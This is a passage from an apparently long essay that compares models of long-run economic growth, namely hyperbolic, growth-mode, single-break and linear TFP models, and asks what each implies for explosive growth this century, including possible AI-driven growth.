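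Even so, a gap of that size is only about one standard deviation in the model, so it is unremarkable on its own. The standard deviation is that large because Roodman's estimates imply random swings in growth of around 10 percentage points a year for an economy as large as today's. In his own data, annual growth since 1990 has stayed between −0.7% and 5.8%. The recent slow years are therefore consistent with the model only because it implies far more turbulence than there has been.

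The forecast date also depends on the data used. If Roodman's series stops in 2000, the median date is 2031. Adding the next nineteen years moves it to 2047, so the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and 28 years away in 2019. With a series by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, the median is 2022. Using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade gives 2073. Roodman prefers the ten-year figures because short-term fluctuations can hide a long-term trend, which is reasonable, but the choice brings the date forward by 26 years. Errors in the ancient figures matter much less. When he scaled them up or down by as much as a factor of 2.7, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

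### What a failed date shows

One can read the failure of the 1960 forecast as a warning about curve fitting in general. The curve had matched population closely for more than two centuries, but growth diverged from it within about fifteen years of publication. The fit had shown no sign of this, and the final years before 1960 were among those the curve matched best.

The other reading is that the curve's failure is consistent with the theory, because the theory applies only while higher output leads to more people, and that had stopped happening.

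The theory deserves more credit if people could have predicted this beforehand, and in part they could. Birth rates in industrial countries had been falling since the nineteenth century, and the demographer Frank Notestein described the pattern in 1945. A reader in 1960 could reasonably have predicted that poorer countries would follow as they grew richer. But the equation did not include falling birth rates, and models that combined them with the older acceleration, such as Ronald Lee's of 1988, came only after population growth had peaked. Nobody could have used the 1960 paper to work out when the link would break. The second reading therefore defends the theory but doesn't make the curve any more useful as a forecast.

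If acceleration stopped because output no longer produces more people, Roodman's median date of 2047 cannot be a forecast for a world in which that remains true. His equation has no term for whether the link between output and population still holds. It averages over about twelve thousand years, in most of which the link held, and extrapolates as though it still does. Someone who believes that AI will restore the link can use the theory to argue for faster growth, but would need evidence about AI to estimate the date.

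Steady-growth forecasts have failed more badly. In Roodman's data, GWP grew by a little under 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1700. Extending that rate to 2019 gives a GWP of about $0.7 trillion, which is a hundred times too low. Steady growth has been the better guide for the last fifty years, but acceleration was better for the 250 years before that.

### Why Roodman reads the infinity as instability

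Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say that singularities never occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

He suggests that the model omits three things that would start to matter as the curve steepened. The first is that inventions take time to spread, whereas in the model each improvement raises output everywhere at once. Adding delays would keep output finite, but it could still become enormous. The second is that people change their behaviour as circumstances change, whereas the model fixes the share of output they invest. The third is that production uses up natural resources and depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

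Roodman simulated an economy with several inputs, in which natural resources slowly renew themselves and production depletes them. The renewal helps at first, and growth takes off about a thousand years sooner than in the version with fixed resources. But soaring output then exhausts the resources, and output falls to almost nothing. The simulation shows that the feedback behind the acceleration can lead to a crash as well as a boom. It doesn't predict a collapse, because its numbers are invented and nobody in it reacts to the shortage.

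Another pair of simulations shows the same result without natural resources. Both economies start with the same population, but one has 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills, and the other has 0.03107. The first barely changes for a long time and then explodes around 1800, while the second, which started with about 0.3% less of each, never escapes poverty. Roodman found a similar split when he fitted his one-variable model to data going back a million years. In that model, 98% of histories starting from the first observation never take off. Either humanity was very lucky or the model is badly incomplete over that span, and Roodman says it is surely incomplete.

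Roodman therefore takes the model's prediction of infinite output only as a sign that economies in which every input depends on output tend to move away from steady growth, either upwards or downwards. That makes the range of possible futures wider than the last century's steady growth suggests. This claim is easier to defend than a predicted date but much harder to test, because both a boom and a collapse would fit it. A long period of steady growth would count against it. The richest countries have had one for over a century, and Roodman allows that this could be either a pause or a lasting change.

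## Do simple models without steady acceleration fit the long-run record as well?

The hyperbola is one of several simple curves that pass close to the long-run record. Critics argue that if several small models fit the last ten thousand years about equally well, and only some of them lead to explosive growth this century, then a good fit is weak evidence for any one model's forecast. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

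The argument works only if a rival model fits about as well as the hyperbola, isn't much more complicated, and predicts something different. A curve with fifty adjustable numbers could pass through nearly every data point, but nobody should trust its forecast. A constant growth rate throughout history doesn't fit at all. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a series by Brad De Long in which growth rates range over five orders of magnitude. Anyone who expects steady growth from now on therefore needs a model in which the growth rate changed in the past, and a reason to think it won't change again.

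### Growth as a series of modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known rival. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. He calls these growth modes and adds them together:

Y = a₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each a sets that mode's size at the start. A new mode is at first too small to visibly affect the total. If farming begins as 1% of output and doubles every 900 years while hunting hardly grows, farming needs about 6,000 years to catch up. The economy's growth rate is then nearly flat for a long time, rises during the changeover, and is flat again afterwards.

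Hanson fitted the formula to 54 estimates of world output from two million BCE to 2000. In his May 2000 revision, the best fit has four terms.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest term in |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The third term doesn't correspond to any obvious way of life. Hanson suspects that the fit needs it only because a plain sum makes the industrial revolution too abrupt. He therefore tried a second version with three modes, in which an extra parameter controls how gradual each changeover is. An old mode x and a new mode y combine as

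Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A higher value makes the switch more sudden, and a value near 0 makes it very slow. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He finds this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while farming and industry complemented each other. In this version, farming doubles every 909 years and industry every 6.3 years, but industry doesn't become the larger part until 2020.

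The average error is 1.8% for the first version and 1.7% for the second. The best hyperbola Hanson could find has an average error of 10% and goes to infinity in 2004. By this measure, growth modes fit better than steady acceleration.

Hanson also fitted both versions to only the data up to 1900. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in De Long's series. The three-term version, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. This is an easier test than a real forecast, because Hanson already knew what had happened in the twentieth century when he chose his formulas.

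Both versions have predicted growth that is too high since 2000. A rough calculation from Hanson's estimates gives growth in 2026 of about 4.7% in the four-term version and about 5.9% in the three-term version, where it is still rising towards nearly 12%. Official growth is about 3.5%. De Long's preferred series adds an allowance for the growing variety of goods, which is probably why it grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Roodman's series over the twentieth century. Even adding that difference to the official figure gives growth of only a little over 4%.

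### One break instead of steady acceleration

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel describes an alternative in words rather than as an equation. In his account, growth was slow for thousands of years, with no clear upward trend, then rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution and settled at a much higher rate. This may have happened because a barrier disappeared or the economy passed a tipping point.

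Many economic historians tell the story this way. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised wages in England, and high wages gave employers a reason to develop labour-saving machines, which could run on England's cheap coal. Trade had started the growth, and invention could sustain it once research became profitable. Garfinkel adds that a theory based on population size has trouble explaining why the change began where it did. China was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people as Britain, yet historians think it made very little technological progress in that period. A defender can reply that the theory is about the world as a whole and that chance decided where the change began. That may be right, but then the theory doesn't explain the event that historians most want to understand.

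Garfinkel also showed that a single break can look like a hyperbola in a regression. He imagines a world with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards. The world is larger after 1700 than before, so a regression of growth rates on size gives an exponent clearly above 0. We therefore can't tell from Kremer's result for the whole record whether growth sped up all along or jumped once.

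To separate the two possibilities, Garfinkel looked at the data from before the jump. He fitted the accelerating equation to population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one observation at a time. The exponent does not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave more weight to observations that cover longer periods, the exponent was above 0 for most of the record. But this depends mainly on the first interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, roughly when farming began. Without that interval, there is again no clear acceleration until the industrial revolution.

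The interval excludes Kremer's exponent of 1, but it comes so close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 that it hardly counts against that estimate. Roodman raised this point in the online discussion of the essay. Any exponent above 0 takes the curve to infinity in finite time, so rejecting 1 doesn't rule out accelerating models or a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had focused on 1 partly because it is far enough from 0 for the difference to show up in crude data.

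### Where the ancient figures come from

Garfinkel puts little weight on his own regressions because he thinks many of the figures are close to guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson explains that De Long calculated early output from population estimates by assuming a fixed relation between population growth and income per head. An output series made this way adds almost no evidence beyond the population estimates.

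The apparent acceleration in population growth before 1500 could come from an error in one estimate. The usual estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 440 million in 1500. Population therefore grew about 42-fold in the first ten thousand years. If it had grown as fast then as it did between 1 and 1500, it would have grown almost 600-fold, so growth seems to have sped up a great deal. But if there were really 240 million people in the year 1, about 40% more than the usual estimate, growth was equally fast in both periods. The usual estimate could easily be that far off.

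Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defends the accelerating models, made a similar calculation in the discussion and provisionally accepted Garfinkel's point. He concluded that the figures for 1 to 1500 provide almost no evidence about acceleration. But he thinks this removes only one piece of evidence. In an accelerating model, the years since 1500 matter about as much as the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 1500, because so much more growth took place in them. Discarding the figures for 1 to 1500 also removes one of the main objections to the hyperbola, because they show slower growth than it predicts.

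Archaeological evidence doesn't depend on guesses about ancient populations. Researchers use radiocarbon to date large numbers of remains, such as charcoal and bones, and treat the number from each period as a sign of how many people were alive. They adjust these counts because older remains are more likely to have decayed. Garfinkel looked at published graphs of these counts for several regions. Most show a short burst of growth, which archaeologists often connect with the start of intensive farming, followed by a long period in which population was flat or fell. In the millennia with a burst, population grew about as fast as the usual estimates of growth between the years 1 and 1500. Garfinkel calls these series weakly in tension with steady acceleration.

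Christiano doubts that radiocarbon counts can settle the question. People who take up farming build different houses and leave different rubbish, so the number of remains can change even if the population doesn't. He also tried models in which growth accelerates but chance plays a large part, and single runs often looked like two separate curves joined together. Garfinkel himself put the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question at about one third. He had also used genetic estimates of past populations, until another commenter explained that these measure "effective population size", which can fall sharply while the number of people rises, for example when one group wipes out and replaces another.

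Later figures are better but still imprecise. Garfinkel recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

### Do the extra parameters pay for themselves?

Christiano's main objection to growth modes is that they are too flexible. A sum of three exponentials has six parameters, a size and a doubling time for each mode, while a basic hyperbola has two. Extra parameters nearly always produce a closer fit, even when the model is wrong. They also make any particular version of the model less likely in advance. Even someone who thinks three modes are as likely as a hyperbola has to spread that probability over far more possible combinations of parameters.

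Whether extra parameters are justified depends on how much they improve the fit. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for weighing fit against simplicity, adds a penalty of about 4 points for each extra parameter when there are 54 observations. Hanson's four-term version has eight parameters, six more than a two-parameter hyperbola, so its penalty is about 24 points larger. Cutting the average error from 10% to 1.8% improves its score by roughly 185 points. On these numbers, the better fit easily justifies the extra parameters.

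But the rule assumes that the errors are independent, and Roodman explained why this matters. Suppose a researcher describes population as

y = f(t) + e

where f is the curve and e is whatever the curve misses. If the researcher says nothing more about e, every curve fits perfectly. Roodman jokes that f could be the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because e would make up the difference. A claim that one curve fits better than another has a clear meaning only if each comes with an error model, a statement of how large the misses should be and how they should behave. Usually the misses should be independent, so that knowing one of them doesn't help to predict the next.

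Roodman's example is an S-curve that levels off around 1950. If it stays at 2.5 billion people from then on, it falls short of the actual population by 0.5 billion in 1960, 1.9 billion in 1980, 3.6 billion in 2000 and 5.1 billion in 2019. The errors are all in the same direction, and a large one makes the next likely to be large. This pattern, called serial correlation, shows that the curve has the wrong shape, even if it passes close to most of the points before 1950.

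Roodman's and Hanson's models both fail this test to some degree. Consecutive observations lie above the predictions of Roodman's model in the nineteenth century and below them after 1990. Hanson reports that the largest errors in his four-term model come from swings that last between 500 and 1,500 years. Observations a century apart are therefore far from independent, and 54 of them contain much less information than the rule assumes. This makes the figure of 185 too high, although nobody can say by how much without an error model for Hanson's curve.

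The 10% error also comes from a deterministic hyperbola. Roodman's version includes randomness, so output can stay far from the central path for centuries. Christiano thinks this version is the fair comparison for Hanson's modes. He makes a testable prediction that it would fit China's population history better than separate exponentials if both models allowed for measurement error.

His case is stronger for the centuries after 1500, where the data are best. Three plain exponentials fit this period badly, because growth rose gradually over several centuries. Hanson's own results support this. Dropping from four terms to three made the fit visibly much worse, and Hanson had to add either the nameless mode or the parameters for gradual change. AI Impacts finds a similar pattern in De Long's data as a whole, where the growth rate rises as the size of the economy raised to a power of about 0.5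 to 0.75.

Garfinkel replies that a transition between two kinds of economy need not look like a sum of exponentials. He also thinks that part of the rise came from a single accident, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas in Europe and Asia after 1500. Farmers could grow these crops on land that was too poor for wheat or rice. China's population appears to have more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, which Christiano took as a sign that growth was speeding up there too. Garfinkel attributes the increase mainly to the new crops and wider trade. He cites estimates that income per head in China fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, which is hard to reconcile with rapid technological progress. Christiano accepted that this burst of growth was probably temporary, but still thought that China might have industrialised within another 500 or 1,000 years, a short time on the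 scale of these models.

They also disagree about what caused the break. Garfinkel lists seven differences between farming and industrial societies, including their energy sources, their political institutions and the lack of organised research in farming societies. Christiano answers that a long list makes a sudden change harder to explain, because all the items would have to change at about the same time. If they changed at different times, growth would rise gradually. Garfinkel responds that they did change within a few centuries of each other and probably helped to cause one another, though he admits that no account of how this happened is fully satisfying.

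Roodman adds that growth modes lack a theory. Kremer's model explains how the economy's growth depends on its present state, whereas Hanson's formula makes growth depend on the date. Read literally, Hanson's formula also implies that industry existed in the year 1, was worth far less than a cent, and was doubling every 15 years. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology, but the equation he fitted does not include this mechanism.

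### Curves that have already turned

Models with growth modes or a single break allow for faster growth in the future. In other models, the recent slowdown is the start of a permanent change.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 1700, he uses the equation

growth rate of N = (1/T) × (1 + N/M)

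with T = 2,800 years and M = 390 million people. While population is far below M, growth is nearly constant at about 0.04% a year. Once population is far above M, growth is proportional to population, as in Kremer's model. So this curve accelerates too, but it would not reach infinity until 3130, and if it had continued there would be only about 0.8 billion people today. Around 1693, Yakovenko switches to a second set of values with a singularity in 2030. He attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, and points out that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. His fit therefore combines steady acceleration with the kind of break that Garfinkel describes.

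Since population can't become infinite, Yakovenko borrows a formula from physics that turns the singularity into a peak:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The 32 stops the denominator from reaching zero near 2030. Far from that date, it makes little difference and the curve is a hyperbola. The full formula gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

Yakovenko's curve fits population well from 1700 to 2023, but the fall it predicts comes mainly from the formula rather than the data. The formula is symmetrical, so population has to fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a similar curve that levels off instead. Yakovenko rejects it because it requires the yearly increase in population to be largest at the date of the singularity, and that increase has already peaked. This is a fair objection to Kapitza's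 curve, but it doesn't show that the decline will mirror the rise. Yakovenko's prediction can be tested soon, since his curve implies that population growth should be down to about 0.4% in 2026 and negative from 2031. The older *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2013) started from a near-hyperbola that had fitted 1,500 years of population up to 1900. Because that curve went to infinity around 2000, Taagepera replaced it with one that takes account of technology and the limits of the earth.

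The writer Magnus Vinding makes a similar case about output. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s but by about 3% in the 2010s, after roughly three doublings in size. In De Long's series, growth had always been faster after three doublings than before them. The three doublings before the industrial revolution, for example, lasted from about 600 BCE to 1715, and growth was faster at the end than at the start. Vinding concludes that the growth rate may have peaked for good around 1960, though he calls the evidence weak.

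Growth has slowed, which neither Roodman's hyperbola nor Hanson's modes predicted. But about half of the slowdown comes from slower population growth, which Kremer's theory can explain. If AI systems could do the work of additional people, that half would be weak evidence about future growth. The rest is harder to dismiss. Some economists also describe recent productivity as rising in a straight line, which implies that percentage growth slows as the economy gets larger.

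### What the rivals predict for this century

| Model | Data | Prediction for this century |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's hyperbola | Output since 10,000 BCE | Output goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047 |
| Hanson's modes | Output since 2,000,000 BCE | If the pattern continues, a new mode that doubles output in days or weeks |
| Garfinkel's single break | Mostly population before 1750 | No definite forecast; steady growth unless there is another break |
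| Yakovenko's peak | Population since 10,000 BCE | Population falls after 2030; no forecast for output |
| Vinding's peak | Growth rates, mainly since 1960 | Growth stays near its present rate or slows further |

Hanson's model is an alternative to the hyperbola, but it also predicts explosive growth. In his three-mode version, output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, output will double every one to three weeks. To estimate when that mode will begin, Hanson assumes that the industrial mode will last for about as many doublings as earlier modes did. Depending on how he counts doublings, his estimates range from 1976, which has already proved wrong, to 2120, with several between 2030 and 2075. Roodman points out that if each new mode is a hundred times faster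 than the last, the one after next could arrive within days, so Hanson's sequence also leads to a singularity.

Hanson's forecast of another growth transition is fragile because it rests on only two or three past ones. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he suggested that, if history is a guide, the economy might move within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. In the December 2000 version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he shortened the doubling time to days and wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" such a change. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, still regards Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. He thinks his own case for a growth explosion this century would be somewhat weaker, but would survive, if growth modes replaced steady acceleration as the account of history.

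Even Garfinkel's single break doesn't imply that growth will stay as it is. He notes that if the growth rate has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, a forecaster with no other information should probably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. He sets no deadline for that jump, and the chance of one this century depends on whether we count by years or by growth. Two jumps in 12,000 years make the chance of another in any given century less than 2%. But Christiano thinks that growth speeds up after a certain amount of growth, not a certain number of years. In Roodman's data, output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE, or about once per jump for every eight doublings. A century of 3% growth contains just over four doublings, which makes the chance of another jump about 40%. Two jumps are too few to show which way of counting is right, but a forecaster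 who expects steady growth until 2100 also has to choose one.

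## Do modern productivity data favour a model in which growth slows?

Forecasts of steady growth usually assume that total factor productivity (TFP) will keep rising by the same percentage each year. Economists can test this assumption on much better data than they have for ancient growth, because records of output, working hours and capital let them calculate TFP for rich countries back to 1890. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that TFP in these records rises by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly falls towards zero.

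### Adding instead of multiplying

The two models differ in one step:

exponential: TFP next year = A × (1 + g)

linear: TFP next year = A + b

In the linear model, the growth rate is b/A, which falls as A grows. The one-variable equation from the start, in which the growth rate is proportional to size raised to the power B, gives the exponential model when B = 0 and the linear model when B = −1.

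Philippon sets US total factor productivity (TFP) in 1947 to 1 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That increase was growth of 2.45% at first, but only about 1.2% after 40 years, when TFP had roughly doubled.

The table compares this line with the exponential curve that matches it in 1947 and 1983, which grows 1.8% a year.

| Year | Linear model | Exponential model | Growth rate in the linear model |
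|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 1965 | 1.44 | 1.37 | 1.7% |
| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.3% |
| 2001 | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.1% |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 3.54 | 0.9% |
| 2047 | 3.45 | 5.79 | 0.7% |

Until 1983 the two curves are never more than about 5% apart, a gap that booms and recessions could easily hide. By 2019 the exponential curve is 28% higher. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) gives a rough rule for how long a forecaster has to wait before the models' predictions clearly differ. With random errors of 1%, the wait is about ten years if growth is 2% a year and twenty if it is 1%.

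Incomes still rise when TFP grows linearly. As TFP rises, firms find it worthwhile to give each worker more capital, so output per hour rises faster than TFP. In Philippon's model, the yearly gain in output per hour keeps growing in dollars but shrinks as a percentage.

### Forecasting years the models had not seen

Philippon fitted a linear and an exponential model of total factor productivity (TFP) to data from 1947 to 1983, then used them to predict TFP from 1984 to 2019. The models fitted the first period about equally well. In the second, the linear forecast stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential forecast ended up far too high. If TFP grows linearly, what economists usually call a productivity slowdown was a continuation of the earlier trend.

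A single split of the data is weak evidence, because economists in 2022 already knew that growth had slowed. Philippon therefore also made forecasts from every year in the record, using only earlier data to estimate the trend each time. For the United States from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's errors were about 25% larger than the linear model's when forecasting ten years ahead, and about 45% larger when forecasting twenty years ahead. He repeated the ten-year test for 23 countries, and the linear model did better in all of them. On average, the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger.

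Many of these countries started well behind the United States, and growth normally slows as a country catches up, as a commenter on *Is growth linear, not exponential?* objects. This applies especially to Taiwan, one of Philippon's most striking examples, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017. The American results are more informative because the United States had no leader to catch up with for most of the period.

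The linear model's better forecasts could still be due to luck. Philippon (2023) tested this in *Additive Growth*, a revised version of the paper, by simulating 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential. The linear model gave better forecasts in about a quarter of them. But its advantage was as large as in the real postwar data in only 2% of all the histories, and in 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

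### The 2026 comparison

Jones and colleagues use US data from 1890 to 2022, excluding 1942–46, and let the trend in both models drift over time. Starting from each year, each model gives a probability distribution for TFP ten years later. It scores well if it gave a high probability to the TFP actually observed.

The comparison starts with a weight of 0.9 on the exponential model and 0.1 on the linear one. The weights hardly move until the 1970s, because growth before the First World War was slow and the jump around 1930 looked a little like exponential growth. After that the linear model's weight rises and, apart from a dip in the 2000s, stays close to 1. The linear model's ten-year forecasts have a typical error of 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, in units where TFP in 1890 is 1. Robert Solow's choice of an exponential in his 1957 paper on measuring productivity was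 reasonable at the time, because he had only the data from 1909 to 1949, and the weights barely change with those years alone.

A weight near 1 probably overstates the evidence. Forecasts that start one year apart share nine of their ten years, so adding up their scores counts much of the same history several times. Jones and colleagues do divide every difference in scores by four, because they don't believe either model is exactly right. They also say they could not reject a curve that bends upwards less strongly than an exponential, which in the one-variable equation means B is between −1 and 0.

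To see which model professional forecasters seem to use, they then convert two sets of forecasts into forecasts of TFP. One is the ten-year productivity forecasts made between 1992 and 2022 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the other comes from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. The survey forecasts match the linear model with a probability close to 1. So do the Council's, until a run of optimistic forecasts between 2017 and 2021. The linear model was also more accurate than the professionals, especially between 2010 and 2020.

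If growth is 1% a year, linear and exponential forecasts differ by less than half a percent after ten years, so the match mainly shows that forecasters had lowered their expectations as growth slowed.

Outside the United States, the linear model again does better in nearly all of the 23 countries. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, but the exception in their table of forecast errors is Greece. The result for China is unclear because its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then grew rapidly. In the July 2026 version, Jones and colleagues state the main claim more narrowly, calling growth in the United States "conditionally additive" and describing the international data only as consistent with that.

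### Do calmer times explain the result?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Report likelihood ratios*, criticises the 2022 paper for not saying how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. Its author found US data since 1954 about 50 times as probable under the linear model. Most of that advantage came from the size of the random shocks, not from the trend. In the linear model, a shock of 0.03 is 3% of TFP when TFP is 1 but 1% when TFP is 3, so percentage growth becomes steadier over time, as it did in the United States after the war. When the author let the shocks shrink in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56. Someone who had thought the models equally likely would then give the linear one a probability of 61%.

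This is a serious objection to the factor of 50, but it applies less to the forecasting tests, which mostly measure how far each central forecast was from the truth. Jones and colleagues also let the size of the shocks change at three dates in both models, and the linear model's weight still ended near 1. The linear model's lead in the postwar data is probably real, though smaller than the most impressive numbers imply.

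### Breaks added after the fact

A single straight line does not fit TFP over longer periods. With US TFP in 1890 set to 1, TFP rose by 0.017 a year until about 1933 and by 0.057 a year afterwards. Extending the first line backwards would give a TFP of zero in 1831, so the slope must have changed earlier as well. To find that earlier change, Philippon used British income per head as a rough substitute for TFP.

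| Period | Yearly increase (TFP in 1890 = 1) | Growth rate just after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, before about 1650 | about 0 | – |
| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.0058 | 0.8% |
| United States, after 1933 | 0.057 | 3.3% |

Philippon dates the first break to between 1650 and 1700 and connects the later ones with the industrial revolutions and electricity. He found all of them in hindsight, using the whole record. He says a statistician relying on the British data would not have noticed the 1830 break until about 1850.

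The history behind the last break is also disputed. Philippon cites the economic historian Alexander Field, who considers 1929–1941 the most technologically progressive years in American history. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer made new estimates in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* and rejected the claim that TFP grew faster in the 1930s than at any other time in the century. There could still have been a break, since TFP rose by larger amounts after the war than before 1930, but its date and cause are less certain.

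Breaks also make a model more flexible. The LessWrong post counts 11 parameters in Philippon's broken line and two in a plain exponential. When its author gave both models breaks at the same dates, the long British series was 3,742 times as probable under the exponential as under the line. The author warns that a ratio this large more likely reflects a programming mistake or a poor fit than the strength of the evidence. A commenter on *Is growth linear, not exponential?* simulated 133 years of exponential growth and found that a line with one break consistently fitted the data better than the exponential that had produced them.

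Jones and colleagues preferred a linear model to an exponential one for the United States since 1890, even though they allowed the exponential model two breaks and the linear model only one. Nobody has a comparable finding for the centuries before 1890, and the exponential model may well describe that period better.

### Is TFP the right thing to measure?

In Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth*, the economist Tyler Cowen notes that GDP in advanced economies has looked more exponential than TFP, at least until recently. He also doubts that TFP is "a real thing". If more innovation is now built into new machines, some of it may be counted as capital rather than TFP, which would make TFP growth look slower.

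Philippon can explain Cowen's first point, because in his model rising investment makes output curve upwards even when TFP follows a straight line. A quadratic curve fits 130 years of US income per head slightly better than an exponential does, though the two look almost the same. Cowen's second point is harder to answer. Philippon gets a straight line only if he counts better education as part of TFP. If he leaves education out, TFP growth slows somewhat faster than the linear model predicts, so the shape of the TFP curve depends partly on what economists include in it.

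The choice of model matters for ordinary forecasts. With a constant population, Philippon's exponential model predicts that US output will double between 2020 and 2060, while his linear model predicts a 59% rise. Projecting today's growth rate to 2100 assumes exponential growth, which the best available data do not clearly support. But an economy growing by 30% a year would exceed both of these increases in under three years, so this disagreement is small compared with the one about explosive growth.

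### Could AI bring the next break?

Philippon's theory is that "new ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it." A better microscope helps chemists find new molecules, and the molecules improve health, but they don't help anyone build a better microscope. For exponential growth, the results of research would have to keep improving the tools of research. He finds this almost impossible to imagine in services "short of a true AI revolution", but such a revolution is the case that matters here.

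He also suggests a model in which TFP follows a straight line but has a 0.5% to 1% chance each year of a break that moves it to a new line. At those rates, the chance of at least one new break by 2100 is between about 31% and 52%. Jason Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, finds this incomplete because a constant yearly chance doesn't explain why past breaks seem to have become larger and closer together, and the model doesn't predict their size. He also asks why computers haven't produced a clear break, or whether one is still to come.

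A new break would be hard to recognise at first. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the US economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth. It estimates the probability that the economy was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 as 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP. Heavy investment in AI may explain the difference, since new equipment raises output per hour before it raises TFP. Using only data up to 1997, the model gives similarly mixed signals for the mid-1990s, although a productivity boom was already under way.

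Even a clear break would not have to bring explosive growth. High growth in that model means something like the late 1990s. If people keep doing the work and capital has its usual share of 0.3, output per hour can grow steadily by 30% a year only if TFP grows by about 21% a year, more than six times the rate just after the break of the 1930s. If TFP instead rose in a straight line, by the same amount each year, that 21% rate would halve within five years because TFP would have doubled.

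If machines did all the work, however, growth would speed up as technology improved, as in the robot economy described earlier, even if TFP grew linearly. Suppose output is A × K, where K now includes the machines that replace workers. If people invest a fixed share s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate s × A − δ. With s × A starting at 10% and δ at 5%, the economy would initially grow by 5% a year. If A rose each year by 1% of its starting value, growth would reach 10% after fifty years.

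## Does the explosion depend on the form of the equation?

In the robot economy just described, growth keeps accelerating, but output never becomes infinite. The one-variable equation behind the hyperbolic forecasts can't produce this path, because any exponent B above 0 leads to both acceleration and a singularity. Ord asks whether the two always go together, or only seem to because economists chose a power law. His paper is about AI systems that improve AI, but the mathematics applies to anything whose growth depends on its own size.

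### Acceleration without infinity

Suppose a quantity A rises at a speed f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Rising by a small amount dA then takes a time of dA / f(A). Adding up these times from the starting value A0 to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A = A0 to infinity

If the total is finite, A goes to infinity on that date. Otherwise, A stays finite forever, however much its growth speeds up. The speed f(A) also has to stay above zero, or growth stops.

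With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, reaching any value A takes 1 − 1/A units of time. That is always less than 1, so A goes to infinity at t = 1. With f(A) = A, which is exponential growth, the time is ln A and has no limit. Ord's main example lies between these two:

dA/dt = A × ln A

The growth rate is now ln A, which keeps rising, so growth is superexponential. But A still never becomes infinite in finite time. If it starts at about 2.7, it takes ln(ln A) units of time to reach a later value A, and that time also grows without limit as A increases. A passes 10^100 after 5.4 units and 10^1000 after 7.7.

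The table compares three imaginary economies that start at size 1 and initially grow by 3% a year. In the second, the growth rate is 3% × (1 + ln y), which is Ord's example with a different starting value and pace.

| Growth rate depends on | Output reaches 10 after | Output reaches 1,000 after | Growth reaches 30% after | Output reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (exponential) | 77 years | 230 years | never | never |
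| the logarithm of output | 40 years | 69 years | 77 years | never |
| output to the power 0.55 | 44 years | 59 years | 55 years | 61 years |

The economy without a singularity reaches ten times its starting size first. It would be hard to tell apart from the hyperbolic economy using rough data that covered only this tenfold rise. Both economies also pass the 30% threshold.

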